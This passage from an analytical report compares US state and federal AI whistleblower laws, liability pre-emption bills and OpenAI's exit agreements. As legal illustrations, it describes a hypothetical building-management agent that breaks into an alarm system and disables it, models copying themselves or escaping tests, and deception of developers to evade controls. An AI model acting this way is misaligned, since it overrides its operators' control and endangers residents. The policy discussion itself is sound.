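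The threat to revoke a lax certifier's licence is least believable when many developers use that certifier. If most frontier developers did, revocation would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and a government worried about competition with China might hesitate. Ball concedes that revocation is a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

A similar argument arose in October 2026 over a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. BSA, a software industry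 trade group, has also expressed doubts about certifiers. It opposed SB 813 partly because it saw too few safeguards for their competence and credibility.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license auditors. The department would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless the auditor showed that it had found the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice.

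But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also contains a liability shield, for auditors instead of developers. After a catastrophe, a victim could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Discovery could not begin until the auditor had a chance to seek dismissal. Some protection seems reasonable, since few firms would audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but limiting victims' lawsuits also gives auditors less reason to be strict.

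### What happens to victims

Under Ball's proposal, victims could still sue the person who misused the model, but criminals often have no money. Ball replies that tort law already serves victims badly. Only about half of what defendants pay reaches victims, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. He contrasts this with the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, an alternative to suing vaccine makers, which delivers an estimated 85 per cent to victims.

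The vaccine programme is a good model, but it compensates injured people from a fund. Ball's outline removes the claim against the developer without providing a fund to replace it. If certified developers paid into such a fund, that would answer much of this objection, and developers could still have the certainty Ball wants.

A state shield would also treat victims unequally. If one cyberattack hurt people in Illinois and Indiana, an Illinois statute might block the Illinois victims' claims, while an Indiana court would probably apply Indiana law to the Indiana victims' claims. Ball would prefer a federal statute because Congress can set one rule for the whole country.

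### What the Great American AI Act would displace

The RISE Act would pre-empt state tort claims directly, while the main federal proposals of 2026 target state safety statutes. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that "development" would cover everything a developer does or directs before deployment. In exchange, the draft would create federal duties for developers, including safety frameworks, outside audits and whistleblower protections.

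The draft would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks.

The draft would leave state tort law mostly in place. It exempts laws of general applicability, and negligence law applies to developers as it does to other businesses. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Trahan said the draft preserves the common law "in full", so the cases against Meta and OpenAI could continue.

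New liability statutes written only for AI would be less secure. A developer could argue, for example, that the ARCH Act specifically regulates development because it covers training. Courts sometimes treat a duty to pay damages as a form of regulation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked an injured patient's claims under state tort law, because Congress had barred states from adding their own "requirements". Whether an AI liability statute survives would therefore depend heavily on the exact wording of the exemption.

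Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. Trahan answers that she accepts pre-emption only with the strongest possible federal standard. She says the three-year limit would force Congress to review the law, which it never had to do with Section 230. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its pre-emption would make it do more harm than good as written.

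Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the pre-emption clause when they turned the draft's safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. The narrower clause would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) confirms that the main targets are still the California, New York and Illinois laws. The ARCH Act would probably survive this version because it concerns compensation. The Future of Life Institute's rule that developers keep test results for six years is less certain to survive, because it pressures developers to disclose the results to plaintiffs.

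A developer might also argue that a lawsuit over a missing warning is, in effect, a disclosure requirement. The exemption for generally applicable laws should defeat that argument, but it doesn't mention the common law. Senator Blackburn's draft does, according to Barnes & Thornburg, so it leaves less room for dispute. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause also has no expiry date, so the three-year limit that Trahan defended in June is gone.

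Anthropic's leaked bill would pre-empt state laws in the same three areas, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Stanciuc doesn't list tort law among the laws the bill would displace. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the clause, which it called "not precise enough."

### Where pre-emption stood in December 2026

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and has the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act. A broader attempt at pre-emption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

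President Trump has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court and directed federal agencies to look for ways to override them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and an agency can do so only with authority from Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

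The next Congress may be more willing to act. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between state laws to outlast the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress could adopt a federal standard. The standard's effect on injured people would depend largely on whether the final text kept an exemption for the common law.

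## How an AI employee's warning is protected under general law, and where the protection stops

A safe harbour gives a developer an incentive to publish what it knows. An employee can disclose the same information without the developer's agreement, but may lose her job for it. In much of the United States, the law protects her only if she is reporting illegal conduct.

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives a hypothetical example of an engineer who wants to report something dangerous but legal. She works on a developer's safety team and finds that a new model, with a little jailbreaking (prompts that get around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and no law forbids the release.

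California's SB 53 now protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but most people who work on AI still depend on older laws that cover every kind of employer. Some federal statutes for particular industries protect workers who report dangers as well as violations. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of railway workers, who have federal protection when they report a hazardous condition in good faith. AI has no equivalent statute, so an AI engineer's rights depend mainly on the state she works in.

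### Telling a manager or a regulator

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. The state's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. But the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, according to FindLaw's copy of the law. If an engineer warns of a danger that she doesn't believe violates any of these, section 1102.5 wouldn't stop the company from firing her for telling the state attorney general, or even her own manager.

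A good lawyer would look for a violation that the employee could reasonably suspect. If the company had falsely told customers that the model passed its weapons tests, she could reasonably believe it had broken consumer protection law. An employee therefore has more protection when a developer lies about a danger than when it says nothing. A breach of SB 53 would also count, because SB 53 is a state statute.

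California protects some reports of danger, but these concern the workplace. A staff notice at CSUDH, a California state university, lists unsafe working conditions alongside violations of the law. The engineer would have more legal protection for complaining about a blocked fire exit in her office than for reporting the model.

In New York and Illinois, the law protects an AI employee who reports a serious danger even if the company has broken no law. Commentators often overlook this. Gantt, a Harvard law student, writes that existing protections "generally only cover employees who report violations of law", and Bullock and Arnold's examples of laws that cover dangers include the Illinois statute but not New York's. Outdated descriptions may be part of the reason. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, New York protected employees until 2022 only if they reported something both illegal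 and dangerous, whereas now either is enough. Illinois extended its statute to cover dangers in January 2025, through *Public Act 103-0867*.

New York's current law requires the employee to reasonably believe that the employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). Illinois law uses the same phrase but requires a good faith belief (Illinois General Assembly, *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*).

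It's uncertain whether a court would call the model a substantial and specific danger. The federal law that protects government employees uses the same words. In the case of a US Park Police chief who had warned of understaffing, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. State courts don't have to follow that approach, but if they did, the engineer's test results would help her much more than a general fear that AI is moving too fast. The company would argue that nobody would be hurt unless a stranger decided to build a weapon and succeeded.

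The table shows whether each state's statute protects a report about a legal but dangerous release, assuming that the danger is substantial and specific.

| Whom she tells | California, section 1102.5 | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | No | Yes | Yes |
| A government agency | No | Yes, usually after telling the company | Yes |
| A private evaluator working for the company | No | No | Possibly |
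| A journalist | No | No | Probably not |

In New York, she normally has to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that her supervisor would hide the evidence or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The last exception would probably apply here, because the company had her team's results when it released the model. New York's broad definition of a public body includes members of Congress and their staff.

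New York also protects an employee who refuses to take part in the dangerous activity, so the engineer could decline to prepare the model for release. California and Illinois protect a refusal only if taking part would break the law.

An employee who wins a retaliation case in New York can get her job back, along with lost pay and benefits, and punitive damages if the company acted maliciously. Illinois adds 9 per cent annual interest on back pay and lets the attorney general investigate and sue. All three states also provide for penalties of around $10,000, a small sum for someone who has lost shares worth a hundred times as much. For AI staff, the most important question may be whether a court will compensate them for lost equity. New York's statute covers "other remuneration" and Illinois's covers whatever makes the employee whole, so both seem broad enough to include it.

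### Telling an outside evaluator or a journalist

Developers sometimes hire outside firms to test their models, and the engineer might trust such a firm more than her managers. California's list of recipients doesn't include outside firms, and New York's covers only supervisors within the employer's organisation.

Illinois law protects an employee who reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer. A manager at a hired evaluation firm might qualify, but an academic who studies the model independently wouldn't. The provision also requires that the employer be made aware of the disclosure, though its grammar leaves unclear who has to do that. Legislators were probably thinking of staffing agencies, so reporting to an evaluation firm would be risky. Reporting to a government evaluator, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,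 would be safer because New York law counts a federal agency as a public body.

Evaluators may have less protection than the developer's staff. The New York and Illinois statutes cover reports about the conduct of "the employer." An evaluation firm's employee who reports a developer's dangerous model is reporting a company that isn't her employer, so a court could decide that neither statute applies. New York does cover independent contractors who have no employees of their own, which would help a freelance tester working directly for the developer. California's Section 1102.5 is broader on this point because its text doesn't require the reported violation to be the employer's.

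None of the three states clearly protects the engineer if she goes to a journalist. A vaguer section of the Illinois statute forbids retaliation for disclosing "public corruption or wrongdoing" and doesn't limit who can receive the disclosure. But a lawful release may not be wrongdoing, and the provision that lets employees sue doesn't mention that section. Government employees have more freedom because the federal law can protect disclosures to the press. The Park Police chief had given her warning to *The Washington Post*.

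### Public-policy claims

If the company fires the engineer and no statute applies, she could still try to sue under a rule that judges created. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. Courts in 44 states, by Wilson and colleagues' count, make an exception for dismissals that would violate a clear public policy, such as firing a worker for refusing to lie under oath.

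They also report that courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statutory violation. California is somewhat more flexible. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's Supreme Court let an inspector rely on federal aircraft safety regulations to sue his employer after he had complained internally that it was shipping defective aircraft parts. The engineer has no comparable regulations on what a model may safely know. She could cite the laws against biological weapons, but they forbid making the weapons or helping to make them, and the company would say it had done neither.

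These claims mostly concern dismissal, so they may not help someone whose employer moves her to a worse job. The Institute for Law & AI adds that even a lawyer often can't predict whether a court will accept such a claim. A doubtful claim could still help the engineer negotiate a settlement if she were fired, but it wouldn't reassure her much while she was deciding whether to raise a concern.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

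Contracts can silence employees even where retaliation is illegal. AI companies commonly require staff to sign broad non-disclosure agreements, and sometimes non-disparagement agreements, which bar them from criticising the company. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against whistleblowers, but few employees want to risk a lawsuit. One AI worker quoted by Wilson and colleagues believed that using a government channel would have breached their confidentiality agreements.

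The best-known example became public in May 2024, when *Vox* reported on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the *Vox* article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement banned signatories from criticizing OpenAI for life and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

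Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the previous month, refused. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. Gantt puts his equity at about $1.7 million, which was 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

OpenAI reversed its position on 23 May. According to NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the company released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it, but not those whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. Senior staff are more likely to negotiate mutual terms, so some of the people who knew most may have remained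 bound.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity. Leaked documents soon cast doubt on this, because he and other executives had signed papers containing the threat, according to Gizmodo. He may have signed without reading closely. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat could keep people quiet as long as they believed it.

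A second, less obvious threat concerned employees' shares, which are worth little in a private company if employees can't sell them. Saunders, who had also worked at OpenAI, complained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the company still hadn't said whether it might bar its critics from ever selling their shares.

Whistleblower law does little about agreements like OpenAI's, because those agreements covered far more than whistleblowing. A former employee who told a podcast that OpenAI was careless, using only public information, would have broken the agreement. The whistleblower laws in California, New York and Illinois wouldn't have protected her, because she hadn't reported anything to a supervisor or the government.

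### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name.

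The signatories complained that whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct. They asked companies to stop using contracts or equity to punish criticism about risk. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and the freedom to discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other channels have failed.

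Saunders, who signed the letter, defends this by distinguishing trade secrets, which could help a rival copy the system, from other information that companies call confidential. "Confidential" can cover everything that isn't public, even things that wouldn't help a rival, such as a meeting at which managers say they don't care whether the system treats people fairly.

Saunders gives the example of a company that promises to answer concerns within 30 days. An employee waits, gets no answer, and then speaks to a reporter while revealing as little confidential information as possible. He thinks the company shouldn't punish her, but he wouldn't defend someone who ignored a working process and posted intellectual property on Twitter. His example is easy because the company missed its own deadline. If it had replied on day 29 that the risk was acceptable, the employee and the company would probably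 disagree about whether the process had failed, and the letter doesn't say who should decide.

### The complaint to the SEC

Some OpenAI whistleblowers also turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets. Their letter asking the SEC's chair to enforce the agency's rules against OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements became public in July 2024, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Wilson and colleagues write that the whistleblowers alleged OpenAI had made staff get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and give up any reward the government might pay them for reporting.

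SEC Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, even if it never sues. The penalties can be small. The first company the SEC punished over a restrictive agreement, the engineering contractor KBR, paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the whistleblower's lawyers. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) discusses whether the agency had the power to make the rule, though a federal court in New York has rejected one challenge.

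Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint and asked OpenAI for its revised agreements and how many times since the start of 2023 employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, according to Wilson and colleagues.

The engineer with the dangerous model could use the SEC rule only if she could connect the danger to a possible securities violation. If the company had told investors that it would never release a model that failed its weapons tests, she could argue that it had misled them. The OpenAI complaint made a similar argument about broken safety commitments. But Wilson and colleagues point out that this approach leaves staff unprotected at a company that made no commitments. Bullock and Arnold raise the same problem about laws that would protect reports only when a company breaks its own policies.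 Companies would then have a reason to write weaker policies.

Even if the engineer found a securities violation, the SEC would be an odd place to send evidence about biological weapons. Its staff are experts in fraud against investors, and it cannot order a company to withdraw a model just because the model is dangerous.

### Trade secrets

The engineer's report might also reveal a trade secret, such as how the company trained or tested the model. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. But prosecutors have to show that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner, according to GovInfo's *Economic espionage*. An engineer who privately warns an official is unlikely to fit that description, so a civil lawsuit from her employer is the more realistic threat.

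Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers some immunity. An engineer can't be held liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law." She can also include trade secrets in a court filing if she files it under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees.

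The words "violation of law" exclude the engineer's case, so federal law doesn't stop a company from suing an employee who reveals a trade secret when warning a regulator about a danger that breaks no law. New York law, however, can stop the company from firing her for the warning.

A California employee who reveals a trade secret to report a crime may not be protected from being fired. The federal immunity protects her from a trade secret lawsuit, but section 1102.5 doesn't apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. The company could argue that it fired her for revealing the secret and not for reporting the crime.

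She could reduce both risks by reporting only the test's result, which may not be a trade secret. But an official would want proof, and the most convincing would be her prompts and the model's answers. The immunity also covers only trade secret law. It doesn't mention breach of contract, so the company might sue her under her non-disclosure agreement, although a court could refuse to enforce that agreement.

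Employers must mention the immunity in any employee contract that covers confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy document that mentions it. The penalty for doing neither is mild. If the company later sues that employee under the federal act, it can't recover extra damages or its lawyers' fees.

### Could wider protection leak dangerous knowledge?

The companies object to broader protection mainly because employees could use it to give away secrets. The Institute for Law & AI supports new whistleblower laws but takes this concern seriously. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a rival's engineer and learn the rival's methods without legal risk. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

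The usual reply is that the law can protect confidential reports to the government without protecting leaks to rivals or the press. Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, which would assure companies that officials were handling their secrets properly and employees that their reports had reached someone able to use them. Wilson and colleagues add that there are few known examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets. This is somewhat reassuring, but the number could be low partly because whistleblowers have had so little protection.

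There is a strong argument for the engineer to take her discovery to the government first. If a newspaper reported that the model helps people make biological weapons, terrorists would learn which model to try, even if she published none of its answers. An official could press the company to fix the model quietly.

This reply works only if the office is secure and employs people who understand the evidence. It also doesn't help if officials receive the warning and do nothing, which is why the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted to keep the option of going public. Saunders proposes a compromise in which an independent body would receive the confidential details and could announce that it has serious concerns about a company without revealing those details. The public would learn less than from a leak, but the company's rivals and people looking for a weapon would also learn less.

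### What developers promise their own staff

Companies can offer more protection than the law requires. OpenAI has said it doesn't "prohibit" employees from disclosing information to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues found this insufficient in 2025, because a company can allow a report and still punish the person who makes it. The statement also didn't appear to cover reports to Congress, and they questioned how many employees knew about it or trusted it.

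Anthropic made a more specific promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. It said it would not use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promised to let staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, but that promise might not cover the engineer, since a release can be dangerous without breaching the policy.

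A company can usually rewrite its own whistleblowing policy, and employees may find it hard to enforce it in court. They may also struggle to compare policies before taking a job. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute assessed seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, which it did after the controversy over its exit agreements.

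## The new AI whistleblower laws and bills, compared provision by provision

Three states now have laws written specifically for frontier developers. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state regular summaries about the models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar publishing duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires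 yearly independent audits. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while the limit in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

RAISE has no whistleblower rules of its own. However, the general whistleblower statutes in New York and Illinois protect warnings about serious dangers that break no law, whether or not RAISE or SB 315 applies. California's section 1102.5 doesn't protect such warnings, so AI staff there depend much more on the whistleblower chapter in SB 53.

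The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered a nearly identical version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

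| | SB 53 | S. 1792 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and others with a work connection |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security weaknesses | Breaches of the AI Act |
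| To whom | Managers, some colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Managers, some colleagues, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| Burden of proof | Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove it would have acted anyway | Same | Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation |
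| Remedies | Court orders, legal fees and other remedies under state law | Her job back, double back pay, compensation and legal fees | Full compensation, with details left to each country |
| Anonymous channel inside the company | Required at large developers | Not required | Each country decides whether employers must accept anonymous reports |
| Ban on forced arbitration | No | Yes | Yes |

### Who is protected

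SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model resulting in injury, and theft of a model's weights resulting in injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around the developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

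It's unclear how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of weights. That reading would cover a large share of a developer's staff, while a narrower one would cover only the safety team, or even just the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but until then employees have to guess whether they are covered before they speak up.

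Section 1102.5 still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but not those who report only a danger. For example, it would protect a salesperson who told the attorney general that her company had published a false statement about its model's catastrophic risks.

An employee may not know whether SB 53 applies to her company, because developers don't always publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Those numbers have probably grown, since developers have trained much more capable models this year.

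S. 1792 avoids most of these problems. It would cover past and present employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would apply to any business that pays them, so a nurse could report a hospital's dangerous use of AI. An employee of an outside evaluation firm could report a developer's model, and the firm could not legally fire her for it. However, the bill protects only individuals, so the developer could still stop hiring the firm.

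The EU directive protects the widest range of people, including a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives if they could suffer at work because of the report. SB 53 has no such rule, which LawAI thinks could discourage whistleblowers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

### How SB 53 lost its contractors

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected contractors. Legislators removed that protection to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amended text was less than a week old.

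The late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). SB 53 limits protection to employees who assess, manage or address risk, and it does not cover contractors. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used almost the same wording, but only to decide which contractors and unpaid advisers counted as employees. It protected ordinary employees whatever their job.

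Critics say the law now leaves out many of the people most likely to see a problem. Developers often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch are particularly concerned about independent evaluation firms, which don't share the developer's interest in releasing the model. If a developer ignores a firm's warning, a non-disclosure agreement can stop the firm from taking it to a regulator, and SB 53 doesn't override the agreement. Koch has an interest in wider protection because he runs a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, but he's right about the gap.

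LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract may be able to avoid the exclusion of contractors by arguing that she's really an employee. This is easier to argue in California than in most states, because California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The argument wouldn't help the staff of an evaluation firm, who are already employees of a different company.

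Ganz and Koch also object that SB 53 relies too heavily on the few people it protects. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. But if it discovers a new danger afterwards, it usually doesn't have to tell the state until someone has been hurt. Until then, the state depends on an employee risking her career to report the danger. Ganz and Koch hope that California's Office of Emergency Services will require more detailed assessments, but the law doesn't clearly give it that power. The office must set up a way to receive summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but each developer decides what to assess and can propose its own reporting schedule.

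### The case for a narrow law

One argument LawAI accepts for limiting protection to safety staff is that they're best placed to judge a risk and will probably send better-informed reports. That could matter a good deal to an attorney general's office with little technical expertise. If thousands of employees could report any danger they believed in, officials might spend their time on weak warnings and miss a strong one. A narrow law also exposes fewer trade secrets and gives companies a clearer idea of which reports they can't punish.

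There was also a political argument for a narrow protection, since a broader one might not have become law and so wouldn't have helped staff. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill a year earlier. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed this one, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet wanted changes to it.

These are better reasons for filtering reports than for letting companies punish the people who make them. SB 53 already requires an employee to have reasonable cause for her belief, and the attorney general can set aside a weak report. A job title is also a poor guide to what someone has seen. An engineer who maintains the company's servers may be the first to notice that a model is copying itself, even if safety incidents aren't her responsibility. The concern about trade secrets applies mainly to leaks, and SB 53 protects only reports inside the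 company or to officials.

### Which dangers count

A danger must pass two tests to qualify as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The first is that a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that could kill 20 people and seriously injure 40 would pass this test.

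The second test is how the harm would happen. The model would have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

LawAI notes that the definition therefore excludes a cyberattack launched by a human using a model, however much damage the attack might do. A developer might also keep secret that its model had found a way to break widely used cryptography, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have. An employee who told the federal government because she feared that criminals would obtain the method might not be protected. The danger in the Tumbler Ridge case was a person with a gun, so the OpenAI investigators who allegedly wanted to call the police about a user weren't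 warning of a catastrophic risk either.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter covers more models than the rest of the law. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to "foundation" models, which are general-purpose models of any size, so covered employees can also report dangers from their employer's smaller models.

S. 1792 sets no minimum number of victims. It would protect an employee who reports that a company hasn't responded appropriately to a danger, as long as the danger is "substantial and specific" and threatens national security or the public's health or safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades and that courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it.

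However, the words "failure to appropriately respond", read literally, might protect an engineer's second warning about a danger but not her first. If she tells her manager on the day she discovers the danger, the company hasn't yet failed to respond. A court would probably avoid such a strange result, but Congress could remove the doubt by covering the danger itself.

S. 1792 would also protect an employee who reports a security weakness that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, even if she can't show that the theft would hurt anyone. Under SB 53, she would have to connect the weakness to a catastrophic risk or to a breach of the law, such as the developer's failure to follow the security practices in its own framework.

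The EU directive covers only breaches of EU law, but these can include ignoring a very serious danger, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

### A warning about 20 lives

Suppose a tester on the safety team of a large California developer finds that an AI agent for managing apartment buildings sometimes breaks into the alarm system and switches it off when an alarm keeps interrupting its work. If the agent disabled the carbon monoxide alarms in a building with 20 residents and the boiler then failed, all 20 could die. Her managers read her results and release the agent anyway. Assume that the release breaks no law and that the company's published framework covers only larger disasters. She tells the state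 attorney general, and the company fires her.

**SB 53 doesn't protect her.** She is a covered employee, and an agent that breaks into an alarm system on its own initiative is carrying out a kind of attack the law covers. But 20 deaths are too few. Even if the agent were running in 100 such buildings, with 2,000 residents in total, she might still be unprotected, because boilers fail at different times and each failure would be a separate incident. She would be protected if she reasonably believed that one faulty update could switch off the alarms in three buildings at once and kill 60 people.

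Section 1102.5 doesn't help her either, unless the company lied to its customers about the alarms or broke some other rule.

**S. 1792 would probably protect her.** The danger is specific because her test results identify the product, the fault and the people at risk, and 20 deaths would surely be substantial. The company might argue that the combination of a failed boiler and a disabled alarm is too unlikely. But she needs only a reasonable belief, and her managers' decision to release the agent is good evidence that they didn't respond appropriately. If she earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for a year, she could get her job back and $800,000 in back pay, plus interest.

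If she worked in New York or Illinois, she would already have a good claim under the state's general whistleblower statute. LawAI notes that New York's law can cover a risk of significant harm to even one person. The result in Europe is harder to predict, because 20 deaths might not count as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

The difference between SB 53 and S. 1792 also affects people whose concerns are serious enough to qualify under both. A tester rarely knows whether a fault could kill 40 people or 60, but under SB 53 she has to defend an estimate, and her employer can hire experts to argue for a lower one. The exact number matters much less under S. 1792.

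Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned the government. Under SB 53, she would have had an arguable case for protection, because a model that escapes from a test is evading its developer's control. But she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the escape could cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. S. 1792 would not have required her to meet that threshold.

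### Where a warning can go

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to her managers, to another covered employee with authority to address it, to the state attorney general or to a "federal authority". The law doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress, whom S. 1792 lists explicitly. SB 53's list strangely omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' own incident reports, although section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported a violation to that office.

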